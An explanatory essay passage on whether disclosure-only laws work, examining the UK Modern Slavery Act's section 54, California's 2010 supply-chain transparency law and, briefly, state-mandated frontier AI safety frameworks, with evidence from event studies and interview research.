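# Do disclosure-only laws work? Modern-slavery statements and AI safety frameworks

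## What disclosure-only laws require and how they are meant to work

A disclosure-only law makes a firm publish or report information but sets no standard for its conduct. California passed such a law about forced labour in supply chains in 2010, and Britain, Australia and Canada later passed their own. In 2025 and 2026, California, New York and Illinois applied the same approach to artificial intelligence, requiring the largest developers to publish how they guard against catastrophe and to report serious incidents to the state. Legislators who choose disclosure hope that publicity will improve firms' conduct without the need for inspectors and prohibitions.

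The alternative is a substantive standard, a legal rule about what a firm must do or achieve rather than say. Britain's Modern Slavery Act obliges businesses with a turnover above £36 million to report how they prevent modern slavery in their supply chains, with no penalty for failing to report, according to Freedom United's *UK promises law for corporate action against forced labor* (2026). Under a disclosure-only rule like this, a firm that honestly reports having done very little has complied. The European Union has instead adopted a substantive standard, a ban on any product made with forced labour. The ban applies whether or not the company did its due diligence, meaning the work of finding, preventing and remedying a risk in its own operations and those of its suppliers.

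### The two kinds of document

Modern slavery is an umbrella term for forced labour, human trafficking and forced marriage. *Global findings*, by Walk Free, a human rights group that campaigns on the subject, puts the number of people living in it on any given day in 2021 at 49.6 million. About 28 million of them were in forced labour, according to UN News' *50 million people in modern slavery* (2022), and this is the form that matters for supply chains. A supermarket rarely coerces anyone itself, but it buys shirts from a factory, which buys cloth from a mill, which buys cotton from a farm where a labour broker may be holding the pickers' passports. The supermarket may not know the farm's name. A modern-slavery statement is a yearly public document in which a firm says what it has done about forced labour in its business and supply chain.

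A frontier AI framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. It typically names some dangers, such as help with building a biological weapon or carrying out a large cyberattack, describes how the developer tests for them, and sets out what safeguards it will add once a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous. Developers wrote the early frameworks voluntarily, but California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, made them compulsory for the biggest companies. *California's Disclosure Gambit*, a Stanford Law School essay on SB 53, objects that the law requires companies to describe what they are doing but never to prove that it works.

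Modern-slavery statements and AI safety frameworks are both forms of policy disclosure, in which a firm publishes its own account of what it does. Fact disclosure means publishing measured events, such as injuries or inspection scores. Most of the good evidence on disclosure is about fact disclosure, but these laws mostly require policy disclosure.

### From publication to conduct

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes the intended mechanism as an "action cycle". A law requires firms to disclose new information, users notice it, weigh it and act differently, and the firms notice the change and respond. If any step fails, the cycle stops. A substantive standard makes clear what a firm must change, but under a disclosure law the firm has to learn this from readers' responses, and different readers need different information.

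A shopper who objects to forced labour can act on a disclosure only if she learns, when choosing a shirt, that it carries a higher risk than another she could buy instead. Nutrition labels come close to meeting these conditions because they are on the packet in a standard format, yet most American shoppers did not change their habits. Hospital report cards did worse. Few patients in the studies that Fung and colleagues review knew of them or used them, and patients kept using hospitals with high death rates. A modern-slavery statement is on a corporate website and has no score. Business customers are more likely to use disclosures, because a bank choosing an AI supplier can pay someone to read frameworks, but that person still needs a way to tell which frameworks are better.

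For disclosure to work through investors, it must give them new figures that they can compare across firms and that bear on future costs. In 1986 the United States began requiring manufacturers to disclose how many pounds of each toxic chemical each factory released. One study summarised by Fung and colleagues found that firms lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the figures came out. Another study followed 40 firms with heavy press coverage and strong share-price reactions. It found that 32 of them cut their emissions relative to revenue, and that the average cut was 1.84 pounds per thousand dollars, against 0.17 for other firms weighted to match their industries. Investor pressure worked roughly as intended here, though there is little sign of a lasting market response and some of the reductions reflected new reporting methods. Investors had a figure to react to, which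 a statement of zero tolerance for forced labour does not give them.

Campaigners and journalists can read disclosures that ordinary buyers will not, but they need detail, time and some way to hurt the firm. American banks have had to disclose their mortgage lending by neighbourhood since 1975, and later by race and income too, and advocacy groups used the data to build public cases against particular banks. Those cases had force because, under a separate law, regulators considered a bank's lending record before approving a merger, so any effect on lending cannot be credited to disclosure alone. Home loans to black borrowers rose 94% between 1993 and 2000. Fung and colleagues rate this system as highly effective, but that seems too strong as a claim about cause, since one of the studies they cite found the law's effect hard to separate from a strong economy and low interest rates.

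Only employees can both read the document and see what the firm does. To make use of that, they must know what the firm has promised, recognise a departure from it and have somewhere safe to report it. The record on workplace chemicals is discouraging. Workers understood only around 60% of the information in the safety sheets that employers had to provide, and most could not easily change jobs or conditions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) counts whistleblower protections among the main instruments for making AI companies more transparent. Employee reporting does look more promising in AI, because the engineer who runs the safety tests can read the framework, whereas a cotton picker in a supermarket's supply chain has probably never heard of the supermarket or its statement.

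Rival firms also read one another's disclosures. If a company describes a practice in enough detail, and the practice seems to benefit the company, competitors can adopt it. But copying the wording is easier than copying the practice, so an industry can converge on boilerplate, text so general that it could appear in any firm's statement and no reader could check it against what happened.

A disclosure law can change a company even if no outsider reads the statement, because the company may discover problems while writing it. It may find, for example, that nobody in purchasing knows which suppliers use labour brokers. The business-law scholar Eric Orts, in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, argues that a duty to report can prompt this kind of internal review. Fung and colleagues note that safety and environmental officers may also use a disclosure rule to win support for changes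 they had urged without success. Some manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures became public, though fear of bad publicity probably explains more of that than learning does. These internal effects depend on who writes the statement, since a law firm filling in a template will not learn much about a company's cotton supply.

The last mechanism is liability for false statements. Orts points to securities law, where a company that lies or hides material facts in its financial reports faces private lawsuits as well as government enforcement. For this to work, a claimant needs a statement precise enough to be false, evidence of what happened, and either a right to sue or an official willing to do so. The threat of liability also gives cautious lawyers a reason to remove every precise statement. That threat may be weak, because most failures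 to disclose injure nobody enough to provoke a lawsuit, as Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) observe in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*.

### The cost condition

Nearly all these routes come down to one condition. A firm changes its conduct when the cost of changing is below the chance that someone notices multiplied by the loss that follows:

C < p × L

Here is the condition with invented numbers. A clothing retailer could trace its cotton to the farm and drop the suspect suppliers for £2 million a year. If it does nothing, there is a 5% chance in any year that someone exposes forced labour in its supply chain, and exposure would cost £20 million in lost sales and legal bills. The expected loss is 0.05 × £20 million, or £1 million. That is half the price of acting, so a retailer that counts only money does nothing. Raise the chance of exposure to 15% and the expected loss becomes £3 million,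 and now tracing the cotton is the cheaper choice. Leaving the chance at 5% and raising the loss to £60 million would have the same effect. (Strictly, p is the amount by which acting lowers the chance of exposure. If a retailer that traces its cotton still runs a 1% risk, the right figure in the first case is 4%.)

With a substantive standard, the state can use inspections and fines to raise both the chance of detection and the penalty. A disclosure-only law leaves both largely to readers. It also gives the firm a third option, which is to improve its statement instead of its conduct. Suppose an impressive statement costs the retailer £50,000, and readers reward it because they cannot see the farms. The statement then earns much of the goodwill that spending £2 million would have earned, so the firm has no financial reason to spend the larger sum. Publication helps only if it makes somebody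 more likely to notice the conduct, and a statement that no one can check against events barely raises that chance.

The condition leaves out managers who would act once they knew, regardless of the costs and benefits. It also treats the firm's estimates as fixed, though writing the document may correct them. For example, the firm might find that tracing the cotton costs a quarter of what everyone had assumed.

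### Why scholars disagree about disclosure

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, who directed a research project on transparency at Harvard, argue that information changes behaviour only when it becomes part of people's existing routines. Users must find the information useful for their own goals, have it when and where they make decisions, and understand it. The firm must be able to detect how users respond and have reason to care. Both the users' and the firm's responses must also further the policy's aim. Dieters who used new nutrition labels to choose low-fat, high-calorie food, for example, responded to disclosure without becoming healthier.

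Fung and colleagues graded eight American systems on this basis. They rated corporate financial reporting, restaurant hygiene grades and mortgage data as highly effective; nutrition labels, toxic-release reports and workplace chemical warnings as moderately effective; and hospital report cards and advance notice of plant closings as ineffective. The ratings date from 2004, and researchers have since disputed some of them, particularly the one for restaurant hygiene grades. None of the eight systems consists of a firm describing its own policies. Fung and colleagues define a transparency system as a mandate for factual information that is regularly updated and lets users compare organisations. Modern-slavery statements are updated every year but hardly meet the other two criteria, so the successes on the list are little evidence that such statements work.

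In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined eighteen disclosure policies and found such policies "frequently ineffective or counterproductive". The American Prospect drew conditions for success from the book, including the prospect of generally agreed performance measures and users who are willing and able to choose differently. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) goes further and advises governments to look for other tools where no agreed metrics exist or where an agency cannot oversee the system. It adds that standards may work better when the aim is a specific outcome, such as the adoption of certain safety practices. This advice poses a problem for AI disclosure because, as Bommasani and colleagues concede, a rigorous science of AI evaluation does not yet exist. They still recommend more transparency, but under the motto "trust but verify", with third-party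 evaluation and incident reporting alongside it.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider are far more hostile to mandated disclosure. They argue that it routinely fails because it needs a long series of unlikely successes from lawmakers, firms and readers. Lawmakers choose it because it looks cheap and offends nobody; the Senate passed the 1968 Truth in Lending Act by 92 votes to none. When a mandate disappoints, lawmakers conclude that the form needs more detail. Meanwhile, readers get more disclosures than they can absorb. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a later summary of the argument, Ben-Shahar (2014) gives the example of home buyers, who receive at least 50 forms at closing, so improving any one of them achieves little.

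Much of this evidence concerns ordinary people making decisions, such as borrowers and patients, so the argument that disclosure overwhelms readers is weaker when the intended reader is a journalist or a pension fund. Ben-Shahar replies that expert intermediaries do not need mandated disclosure, but that is hard to accept when the firm holds the facts, because a campaign group cannot compel a company to list its suppliers. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's account of how firms behave applies almost unchanged to policy disclosure, which gives firms a great deal of choice over wording. They describe disclosers who obey the letter of a mandate but not its spirit, and who choose flattering words when they can. When American health plans had to reveal how they paid their doctors, almost none mentioned that the incentives might distort treatment.

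Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, agrees with "roughly 85%" of what Ben-Shahar and Schneider wrote but objects that they never define success. Some disclosures are meant to help people choose among existing products and others to make sellers improve the products, and the two aims need different tests. Ben-Shahar and Schneider had cited a study in which only 22% of patients could work out the carbohydrates in two slices of bread from the label. That is a dismal level of understanding, yet after labels became compulsory, high-fat salad dressings lost market share to low-fat ones, a change that a survey of readers would not have detected.

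### Four levels of effect

Arguments about whether disclosure "works" often conflate four levels of effect. The lowest is publication, meaning whether the firm produced the document. The second is information, or whether a reader could learn anything from it. The third is conduct, or whether the firm did anything differently because of the law. The fourth is harm, or whether fewer people ended up in forced labour or fewer dangerous incidents occurred. Each level needs its own evidence. Counting statements shows whether firms published them, and a careful reader with a scoring sheet can judge whether they are informative.

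Neither exercise can show how firms behave, however many documents the researcher reads. A firm may publish a detailed statement because it overhauled its purchasing or because it hired a better writer, and a diligent firm may publish a thin one because its lawyers advised it to put little on paper. Statements that improve over time don't show better conduct either, because firms can learn what scorers reward. To find an effect on conduct, Craswell explains, researchers need good measurements of what firms did before and after the rule, and a way to rule out other causes. For example, American cars became more fuel-efficient after the government began publishing fuel ratings, but fuel standards and taxes on inefficient cars encouraged the same change.

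Harm is even harder to measure. Reported toxic releases fell substantially, but some factories had switched to unlisted chemicals that may have been worse, and Fung and colleagues could not say whether public health had improved. For forced labour, even the baseline is uncertain. Researchers cannot tell from a single worldwide estimate of 28 million people in forced labour whether one country's reporting law freed anyone, so a study of such a law has to look for evidence closer to the supplier.

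## The UK Modern Slavery Act: statements without required content

The British Parliament passed the Modern Slavery Act in March 2015. Most of the Act concerns crimes by individuals. It brought older offences together, raised the maximum sentence for serious ones to life imprisonment and added safeguards for victims. Section 54, which is about a page long, deals with companies and the transparency of their supply chains. The UK government's *Modern Slavery Bill Factsheet* promised that this section would "harness consumer and investor pressure", and the government hoped for a "race to the top" in which firms would compete to be seen doing more.

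### What section 54 requires

Section 54 of the *Modern Slavery Act 2015* applies to companies and partnerships that supply goods or services, do at least part of their business in the UK and have a yearly turnover of at least £36 million. Worldwide turnover counts, and the firm can be incorporated anywhere, so a foreign retailer with a few British shops may have to report. The section covers around 22,000 organisations, according to *Immigration and Asylum Bill* (2026), the Home Office's impact assessment of a bill that would amend it.

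Every financial year a covered firm must prepare a statement, which can take one of two forms. It can describe the steps the firm took that year to ensure that slavery and human trafficking were not taking place in its business or supply chains, or it can declare that the firm took no such steps. A company's board must approve the statement and a director must sign it. The firm then publishes it on its website, with a prominent link from the homepage. (A firm without a website has 30 days to send a copy to anyone who asks in writing.)

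The section then lists six topics that a statement "may", but need not, cover: the firm's structure and supply chains, its policies, its due diligence, where the risks lie and how it manages them, how effective its efforts have been, and the training available to its staff. The government's explanatory notes to the *Modern Slavery Act 2015* confirm that firms need take no action beyond preparing the statement. Effectiveness is the topic closest to fact disclosure, but the Act lets each firm measure it by whatever performance indicators it considers appropriate. If one retailer counts the factories it inspected and a competitor counts the employees who finished an online course, both have followed the Act's suggestion, but readers can't use the results to rank them.

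A firm can therefore obey the law with a single sentence. A clothing retailer complies in full if its board approves the words "We took no steps this year to keep slavery out of our business and supply chains", a director signs them and its homepage links to them. Officials wrote in the explanatory notes that many businesses would choose to cover the six topics, which would make statements easier to compare. But a firm that has done nothing has a good reason not to say so, because that admission is the one kind of statement a journalist could easily use. It can instead email its suppliers a policy and describe that at length, or publish nothing and wait to see whether anyone complains.

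If a firm publishes no statement, the Secretary of State, the government minister responsible, can ask the High Court for an injunction ordering the firm to comply. A firm that defies the order may face an unlimited fine, according to UNODC's *The United Kingdom Modern Slavery Act*. The section gives no similar power to campaigners, competitors or workers. Clifford Chance's *Proposed reforms to strengthen corporate reporting under UK Modern Slavery Act* (2026) describes the injunction as the only enforcement tool.

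An injunction is a weak remedy even on paper, because it can only make a firm write the statement it already owed, and one sentence would be enough. Under the cost condition, a firm that waits for the court order loses little more than its legal fees. DLA Piper's *UK modern slavery reporting* (2026) reports that there has never been any enforcement action under the section, so no firm has yet had to pay even those.

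### How many firms publish

The usual estimate is that about 40% of covered firms have not complied. It appears in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK Modern Slavery Act* (2021), a review of the law's first five years by a charity that ran a public registry of the statements. The briefing gives no method for the figure, and it is unclear whether the 40% includes only firms that published nothing or also firms whose statements lacked, say, a director's signature.

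Nobody could calculate the compliance rate precisely, because section 54 does not require firms to register or to send their statements to the government. A researcher would have to work out from company accounts which firms are above the threshold and then search their websites one by one. Corporate groups make this harder because a parent company may publish one statement for twenty subsidiaries, each of which then appears not to have reported.

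The 40% non-compliance figure is best read as a rough guess. The Home Office itself wrote in June 2026 that the level of non-compliance "is unknown", and the Centre's own collection does not settle it. The Centre gathered over 16,000 statements between 2015 and 2020, far fewer than the 110,000 that 22,000 organisations would have produced by reporting separately for five years. But it was looking at some of the largest global companies, and group statements account for an unknown part of the gap. Even if the true rate were only half as high, more than 4,000 firms would still be neglecting a duty that they could meet with one sentence.

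### What the statements contain

The Centre criticised the statements that did appear as too general. It found that, with no compulsory topics, companies did not address the risks in their own sectors and the regions where they operated. A fish importer that buys from Thailand could publish the same boilerplate as a software company that rents offices in Leeds.

Earlier reviewers had found much the same. *The Organizational Dynamics of Compliance With the UK Modern Slavery Act* (Monciardini, Bernaz and Andhov, 2019) summarises several studies that found the first statements were generally of a low standard. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner, a post the Act created, called the 2016 statements "patchy in quality" despite some encouraging changes. CORE, a coalition of campaign groups, found that firms wrote little about due diligence and still relied heavily on audits by outside inspectors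 or sometimes the suppliers themselves.

That reliance on audits matters because research cited by Monciardini and colleagues found audits ineffective at detecting forced labour. A picker whose labour broker is holding their passport is unlikely to tell an inspector, and the inspector may never reach the farm. A statement that reports 500 supplier audits can therefore look concrete but reveal almost nothing about whether anyone was coerced.

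Another difficulty is that Section 54 defines slavery and trafficking by reference to criminal offences. The Centre objects that firms can therefore leave out lesser labour abuses, even those that lead to forced labour or are a clear sign of it. For example, if a factory withheld a month's wages from every new worker, a buyer's statement would not have to mention it, even though a buyer who knew might ask whether the workers were free to leave.

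There is little sign that a decade of practice fixed these problems. BIICL's *Strengthening Transparency in Supply Chains in the Immigration and Asylum Bill*, a 2026 briefing from a legal research institute, concludes that companies have largely either submitted poor-quality statements or failed to publish any. Osborne Clarke's *UK Immigration and Asylum Bill transforms modern slavery reporting by businesses* (2026), from a law firm that advises such companies, is milder, describing compliance as inconsistent and statements as varying significantly in quality. Neither assessment is entirely disinterested, since campaigners want a tougher law and law firms sell help in complying with one. Still, no source on either side claims that the typical statement is informative.

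The Centre goes further and concludes that the Act "has not driven significant improvement in corporate practices". That may well be right, but showing it requires evidence of companies' conduct from sources other than their statements.

### Whether firms acted differently

Some of the evidence comes from universities. Many have turnovers above the Act's £36 million threshold, and they have supply chains for laptops, lab coats, catering and cleaning. In *Organisational responses to mandatory modern slavery disclosure legislation*, Rogerson and colleagues (2020) used universities to test whether disclosure leads to a race to the top. If disclosure makes organisations compete, the better performers should pull ahead, the others should follow, and statements should become more detailed over time.

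The researchers interviewed staff at more than a quarter of the universities covered by the Act and read what those universities had published. They found that universities had responded as a sector instead of trying to outdo each other. The statements still contained little detail, barely differed from one another and had led to little meaningful action. The universities also lacked the capacity to manage their supply chains, and their governing boards paid the subject too little attention.

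These interviews are better evidence about conduct than any count of statements, because the people interviewed knew what their institutions had done and had reason to exaggerate it. The evidence still has limits. Public pressure is probably weaker on universities than on supermarkets, because universities do not sell branded goods in shops and few students choose a course based on where a university buys its supplies. The study also did not measure purchasing before and after 2015.

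Monciardini and colleagues studied firms that face more of that pressure. They analysed the statements of ten food and tobacco companies in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed firms, and interviewed people from business, civil society and government. They wanted to learn how companies decide what "complying" means when the law barely defines it.

One explanation comes from Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law who studied American rules against discrimination at work. She argued that when a law is vague, firms end up defining what counts as compliance, and officials later adopt the firms' definition. She called such law "endogenous" because the organisations it is supposed to regulate have helped to make it.

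Edelman describes six stages. First, a legislature passes an ambiguous rule. Second, managers learn about it from lawyers, consultants and compliance staff instead of reading it themselves, and these advisers tend to present it as a risk to the company. Third, the company sets up visible structures to show attention to the law, such as a policy, an office or a complaints procedure, and similar structures spread quickly to other firms. Some are effective, but many are merely symbolic. Fourth, the staff who run the structures day to day gradually fit them to ordinary business goals. Fifth, the structures start to protect the firm, because victims and their lawyers are slower to complain about a company that appears to take the matter seriously. Sixth, courts and legislators treat the presence of the structures as proof of compliance without asking whether they work.

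The fourth stage, which Edelman calls the managerialization of law, happens in four ways, each with a counterpart in supply chains. Firms can handle disputes internally, as when a worker's complaint goes to the buyer's hotline and no further. They can shift the legal risk to suppliers by making each one sign a promise that it uses no forced labour. They can separate the rules from the business, so that the ethics team writes a policy while the purchasing team keeps rewarding whoever gets the lowest price. And they can change the vocabulary, so that the coercion of a worker is listed as a reputational risk.

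Monciardini and colleagues applied only the first four stages to the Modern Slavery Act, because in 2019 there were too few court cases to test the last one and it was too early to tell whether symbolic structures were deterring victims. They found that compliance professionals in the ten companies were central to interpreting the ambiguous rules, and that responses varied. They warn against automatically praising firms that go "beyond compliance", because the extra activity may just add structures that do nothing about slavery. In Edelman's account, though, compliance staff who believe in a law's purpose can use its vagueness to push their employers to do more than it strictly requires.

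The theory fits the facts of section 54 very well, and it explains why large companies spend money on programmes that may achieve little, which laziness alone would not. But it can be made to fit almost any outcome, because it can count a missing policy as ignoring the law and an existing one as symbolic. Telling a symbolic programme from a substantive one requires evidence of what happened to the workers, which the study's ten statements and interviews in Britain cannot provide. The study is good evidence of how section 54 could fail inside a well-run company, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

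### What investors expected

Investors were supposed to be part of the pressure, and their reaction is at least measurable. Cousins, Dutordoir and colleagues (2019), in *Shareholder wealth effects of modern slavery regulation*, examined how share prices moved as the Act made its way into law. They used an event study, which compares a share's return on the day of some news with the return that would have been normal given what the market did. In simplified form:

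R = a + bM + gD + e

Here R is the return on the affected firms' shares on a given day, M is the market return, D is 1 on the day of the news and 0 on other days, and e is the unexplained part of the return. The main estimate is g, the abnormal return. If the shares would normally have risen 1% on such a day but rose 0.6%, g is minus 0.4 percentage points.

The effect of a new law on share prices is harder to measure than the effect of company news. When 300 firms announce their profits on different days, the effects of unrelated news tend to cancel out. A vote in Parliament affects every firm on the same day, so unrelated news that day can move all their share prices and look like an effect of the vote. Cousins and colleagues used a version of the method designed for events that share a date.

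They studied 357 British firms in the FTSE All-Share Index and identified eight events leading to the Act's adoption. They found no significant share-price reaction to any of the events or to all eight together, and the result held in many alternative tests. The American toxic-release figures, by contrast, did move share prices.

The absence of an average effect has several possible explanations. Investors may have thought the law would be ineffective, expected its costs and benefits to roughly cancel out, or expected changes that were important to workers but too small to show up in a share price. For example, a hypothetical company worth £5 billion might have to spend an extra £2 million a year on tracing its suppliers. If investors value that cost at £20 million in total, the shares should fall by 0.4%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary daily movements.

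The researchers then compared 205 firms with one another and did find differences. Firms with cleaner records, judged by their past involvement in social incidents and their policies on labour standards, had better share returns around the eight events. Cousins and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the Act gave such firms a competitive advantage. Firms in industries with a high risk of slavery also did better, perhaps because investors expected those industries to clean up. Firms with good records in high-risk industries did best. The pattern did not appear in a check of days without relevant news, which makes coincidence less likely.

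How much a firm had already disclosed about its social responsibility made no difference to investors' reaction. This is awkward for a law built on disclosure, because investors seem to have responded to what firms had done, not how much they had written about it. Cousins and colleagues suggest an explanation more favorable to disclosure, that earlier reports did not cover what section 54 would call for and so gave investors little information about the costs ahead.

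The eight events took place during the law's adoption, before firms had to publish anything, so the share prices reflect the profits investors expected rather than the effect of actual statements. Forced labour can be profitable for a buyer who is never caught, so share prices might fall even if the law freed workers, and a rise would not show that it had.

### The case for the Act

Defenders of section 54 reasonably reply that it brought forced labour to the attention of company directors who had not previously thought about it, even though it was never going to end the practice by itself. *Reading Section 54 of the Modern Slavery Act 2015 socio-legally*, an Oxford abstract, calls the section "a breakthrough in raising awareness" despite its light enforcement.

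Mike Barry, then director of sustainable business at the retailer Marks & Spencer, gave the most specific testimony. He told a parliamentary committee that the law had "driven consistency in the marketplace" and had prompted the company to look further into its own business, where it had found things to improve. This fits the idea that a firm can learn from preparing its statement. Monciardini and colleagues also mention reports by the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers and by a procurement institute that suggested more interest in modern slavery after 2015.

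A law that makes 22,000 boards approve a statement probably affected what at least some of them discussed. Marks & Spencer sent its director of sustainable business to Parliament, but most firms with a turnover of £36 million don't have such a director, so its case is hardly typical. When researchers asked at universities, they found that boards were still not paying enough attention, although a governing body had to approve the statement every year. A board can approve a document in two minutes. Section 54 most likely helped people who already wanted to act, mostly in large consumer businesses, and left many other organisations largely unchanged.

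Defenders also credit the Act with inspiring laws abroad. DLA Piper describes it as widely regarded as the first of its kind in the world, although California passed a similar law in 2010. Australia and Canada did later pass reporting laws. Australian legislators took up the British idea but dropped one of its central features by making the content compulsory. Imitation shows that lawmakers liked section 54, but not whether it left suppliers' workers better off.

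The Home Office reports that companies have been calling for a stronger regime, so that firms that spend money on tackling modern slavery are not at a disadvantage. This is further evidence that the race to the top has not worked. If it had, customers and investors would have been rewarding those firms, and there would be no disadvantage to complain about.

### From guidance to proposed duties

According to BIICL, two official reviews had already identified the lack of compulsory content and of sanctions, among other weaknesses in the Act. The Home Secretary commissioned the first, which reported in 2019, and a House of Lords committee published the second, *The Modern Slavery Act 2015: becoming world-leading again*, in 2024. Ministers accepted most of the recommendations but at first carried out only those that needed no legislation.

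The main result was new guidance in 2025. The Home Office's *Transparency in supply chains* advises firms on how to write a good statement and encourages them to follow the spirit of the law as well as the letter. It promotes a government registry where firms can voluntarily upload their statements, and it again refers to a race to the top. But guidance cannot change a legal duty. Travers Smith's *Modern Slavery Act*, written about eighteen months later, still describes the requirements as "both easy to fulfil and difficult to enforce".

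Legislation followed on 30 June 2026, as part of a large and contentious Immigration and Asylum Bill. The Bill would make the six suggested topics compulsory, and a firm that had taken no steps would have to explain why. The signing director would declare the statement accurate to the best of their knowledge and belief. Firms would have to submit statements electronically within six months of the end of their financial year, and public bodies above a budget threshold would also have to report. Ministers could introduce fines of up to £1 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a retailer with a turnover of £10 billion could be fined up to £100 million. The Commons sent the Bill to the House of Lords on 18 November, according to the Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026), and ministers expect it to become law in 2027.

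These changes would deal with the missing statements. A central registry makes it easy to see which firms have not reported, and a fine gives them a reason to do so. The accuracy declaration might make directors ask more questions before they sign, but it may equally lead their lawyers to remove specific claims that could turn out to be wrong.

The Bill would not require firms to do anything about slavery. The Home Office says in its impact assessment that the legislation "does not mandate a minimum level of action" and that this "will remain unchanged". It expects the continuing costs of reporting on the compulsory topics to be minimal because firms can say where they have done nothing. It estimates that businesses will spend £2 million over ten years on uploading their statements, or about £9 a year for each of the 22,000 organisations. It treats firms' spending on preventive work as an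 indirect cost and does not estimate it.

The official measures of success have the same gap. The department will look for more statements in the registry, penalties that lead non-compliant firms to publish, coverage of all six topics and the start of reporting by public bodies. All of these concern publication or information, and a government could meet every one without any buyer changing a supplier. This resembles Edelman's last stage, in which lawmakers adopt the structures that firms have built, such as policies and training programmes, as the legal definition of compliance. BIICL expects the Bill to produce more statements but not much better ones.

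Ministers seem to have reached a similar view. On 4 November 2026 the business secretary told Parliament that a government review had found the existing framework "overly reliant on voluntary action and reporting measures" (Reynolds 2026, *Responsible Business Conduct*). He promised a separate law that would require the largest businesses to identify, assess and address the risk of human rights abuses and labour exploitation in their operations and supply chains. It would apply to British firms with a worldwide turnover above £350 million and to foreign firms that earn more than that in the UK. A regulator could investigate goods suspected of being made with forced labour and order them withdrawn from the market in Great Britain.

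| | Section 54 now | Immigration and Asylum Bill | Due diligence law promised in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Firms with turnover of at least £36 million | The same firms, plus larger public bodies | Businesses with turnover above £350 million |
| What they must publish | Steps taken, or that there were none | Six set topics, with reasons for any inaction | Not yet specified |
| What they must do | Nothing further | Nothing further | Identify, assess and address risks |
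| Sanction | Injunction ordering publication | Fine of up to £1 million or 1% of turnover | Withdrawal of goods; other penalties not yet specified |

The government made this promise while it was still putting a reporting reform through Parliament, and the research was not the only reason for the change of direction. Britain's approach no longer matched that of its trading partners, and the United States had cited its weak safeguards against forced labour when justifying new tariffs, according to the BIST Committee's *Government will legislate on forced labour in supply chains after BIST reports* (2026). The committee of MPs had pressed for a change since a hearing at which a representative of the fashion company Shein repeatedly declined to confirm whether its products contained Chinese cotton.

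The proposal is also narrower than the European Union's ban. The British regulator could order goods off the market only if it found forced labour and the firm had failed in its due diligence, so a firm that had done its checks properly could keep selling a product even if forced labour was used to make it. Firms with turnovers between £36 million and £350 million would still only have to report. Ministers have said only that they will legislate "as soon as parliamentary time allows", and the committee's chair has asked for a timetable, a properly funded regulator and meaningful consequences for firms that fail to comply.

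## California's 2010 supply-chain transparency law: did suppliers' conduct change?

The California Transparency in Supply Chains Act of 2010 is the oldest modern-slavery reporting law. The most direct study of whether such a law changed companies' conduct examined this Act and found that suppliers' treatment of workers improved. But researchers who read the statements retailers published under the Act thought most of them were nearly empty, and a court later used the Act to protect a company from customers who wanted to know more.

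### Five topics and one enforcer

The Act grew out of a campaign by the actress Julia Ormond, who founded an anti-slavery group in 2007 and tried to survey companies about labour in their supply chains. The campaign drew 67,000 emails from consumers and 58 responses from companies, according to *Regulatory Costs and Vertical Integration* (Yu, 2024). State senator Darrell Steinberg introduced a bill in 2009, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger signed it in September 2010, and it took effect in January 2012.

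The Act applies to retailers and manufacturers that do business in California and have worldwide gross receipts above $100 million a year. It does not cover banks. Companies covered by the Act must disclose their efforts to eradicate slavery and trafficking from their "direct supply chain for tangible goods" (Justia, *2020 California Code*, 2020). For a supermarket that sells shirts, this wording covers the shirt factory more clearly than the cotton farm two steps further up the chain.

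A covered firm must address five topics on its website, with a conspicuous link from the homepage. It must say whether it checks its supply chain for the risk of slavery (and whether a third party does the checking), audits its suppliers, makes direct suppliers certify that their materials comply with the law, holds staff and contractors to account when they break company standards, and trains the people who manage its supply chain. California's law formally requires more than Britain's section 54, which only suggests topics. But *Human Trafficking, Corporate Liability, and the Courts* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2016) points out that a firm with no policies can comply by saying so.

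Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and only by asking a court for an injunction. The enforcement clause, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, also preserves any remedy available under other laws, which became important when customers began to sue. In 2015 the attorney general, Kamala Harris, wrote to more than 1,700 companies about the Act. The letters asked them to submit information about their disclosures voluntarily, according to Faegre Baker Daniels' *What Retailers Need to Know About the California Transparency in Supply Chains*. The letters surprised many companies and their lawyers, according to Navarro's *California enforces supply chain disclosure law* (2015), although the Act had been in force for more than three years.

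### A study of conduct

Guoman She, an accounting researcher at the University of Hong Kong, published *The Real Effects of Mandatory Nonfinancial Disclosure* in The Accounting Review in 2022. The paper examines whether companies covered by the Act did more to police their suppliers, and whether the suppliers then treated workers better. Both happened, according to *Power to the Stakeholders*, an account of the study by the same university's business school. Suppliers' human-rights performance improved by 15%, and their labour-law violations declined. Some covered firms stopped buying from bad suppliers, and some started buying from good ones.

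Suppliers might have improved after 2010 anyway, because factory conditions were attracting more attention everywhere. The study deals with this by comparing two changes, a method that economists call difference-in-differences:

Effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

A is the average outcome for covered firms and B is the average for the comparison group. The subscript 0 means before the law and 1 means after it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average score of covered firms' suppliers rose from 40 to 50 while that of other firms' suppliers rose from 40 to 44. The covered firms' suppliers would probably have gained 4 points without the law, so the estimated effect is the remaining 6 points, or 15% of the starting score. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law, which nobody can observe directly.

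The California Attorney General's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explain that one test for coverage is whether a company identifies itself as a retailer or manufacturer on its California tax return. Researchers cannot see tax returns, so it is hard for them to sort firms into the two groups. Guoman SheAID instead used public evidence of business in the state, and Yu later adopted the approach with small changes. Large retailers and manufacturers counted as covered if they had their headquarters or legal home in California, if more than 20% of their factories were there according to federal toxic-release reports, or if California made up more than 20% of the mentions of states and countries in the main parts of their annual reports.

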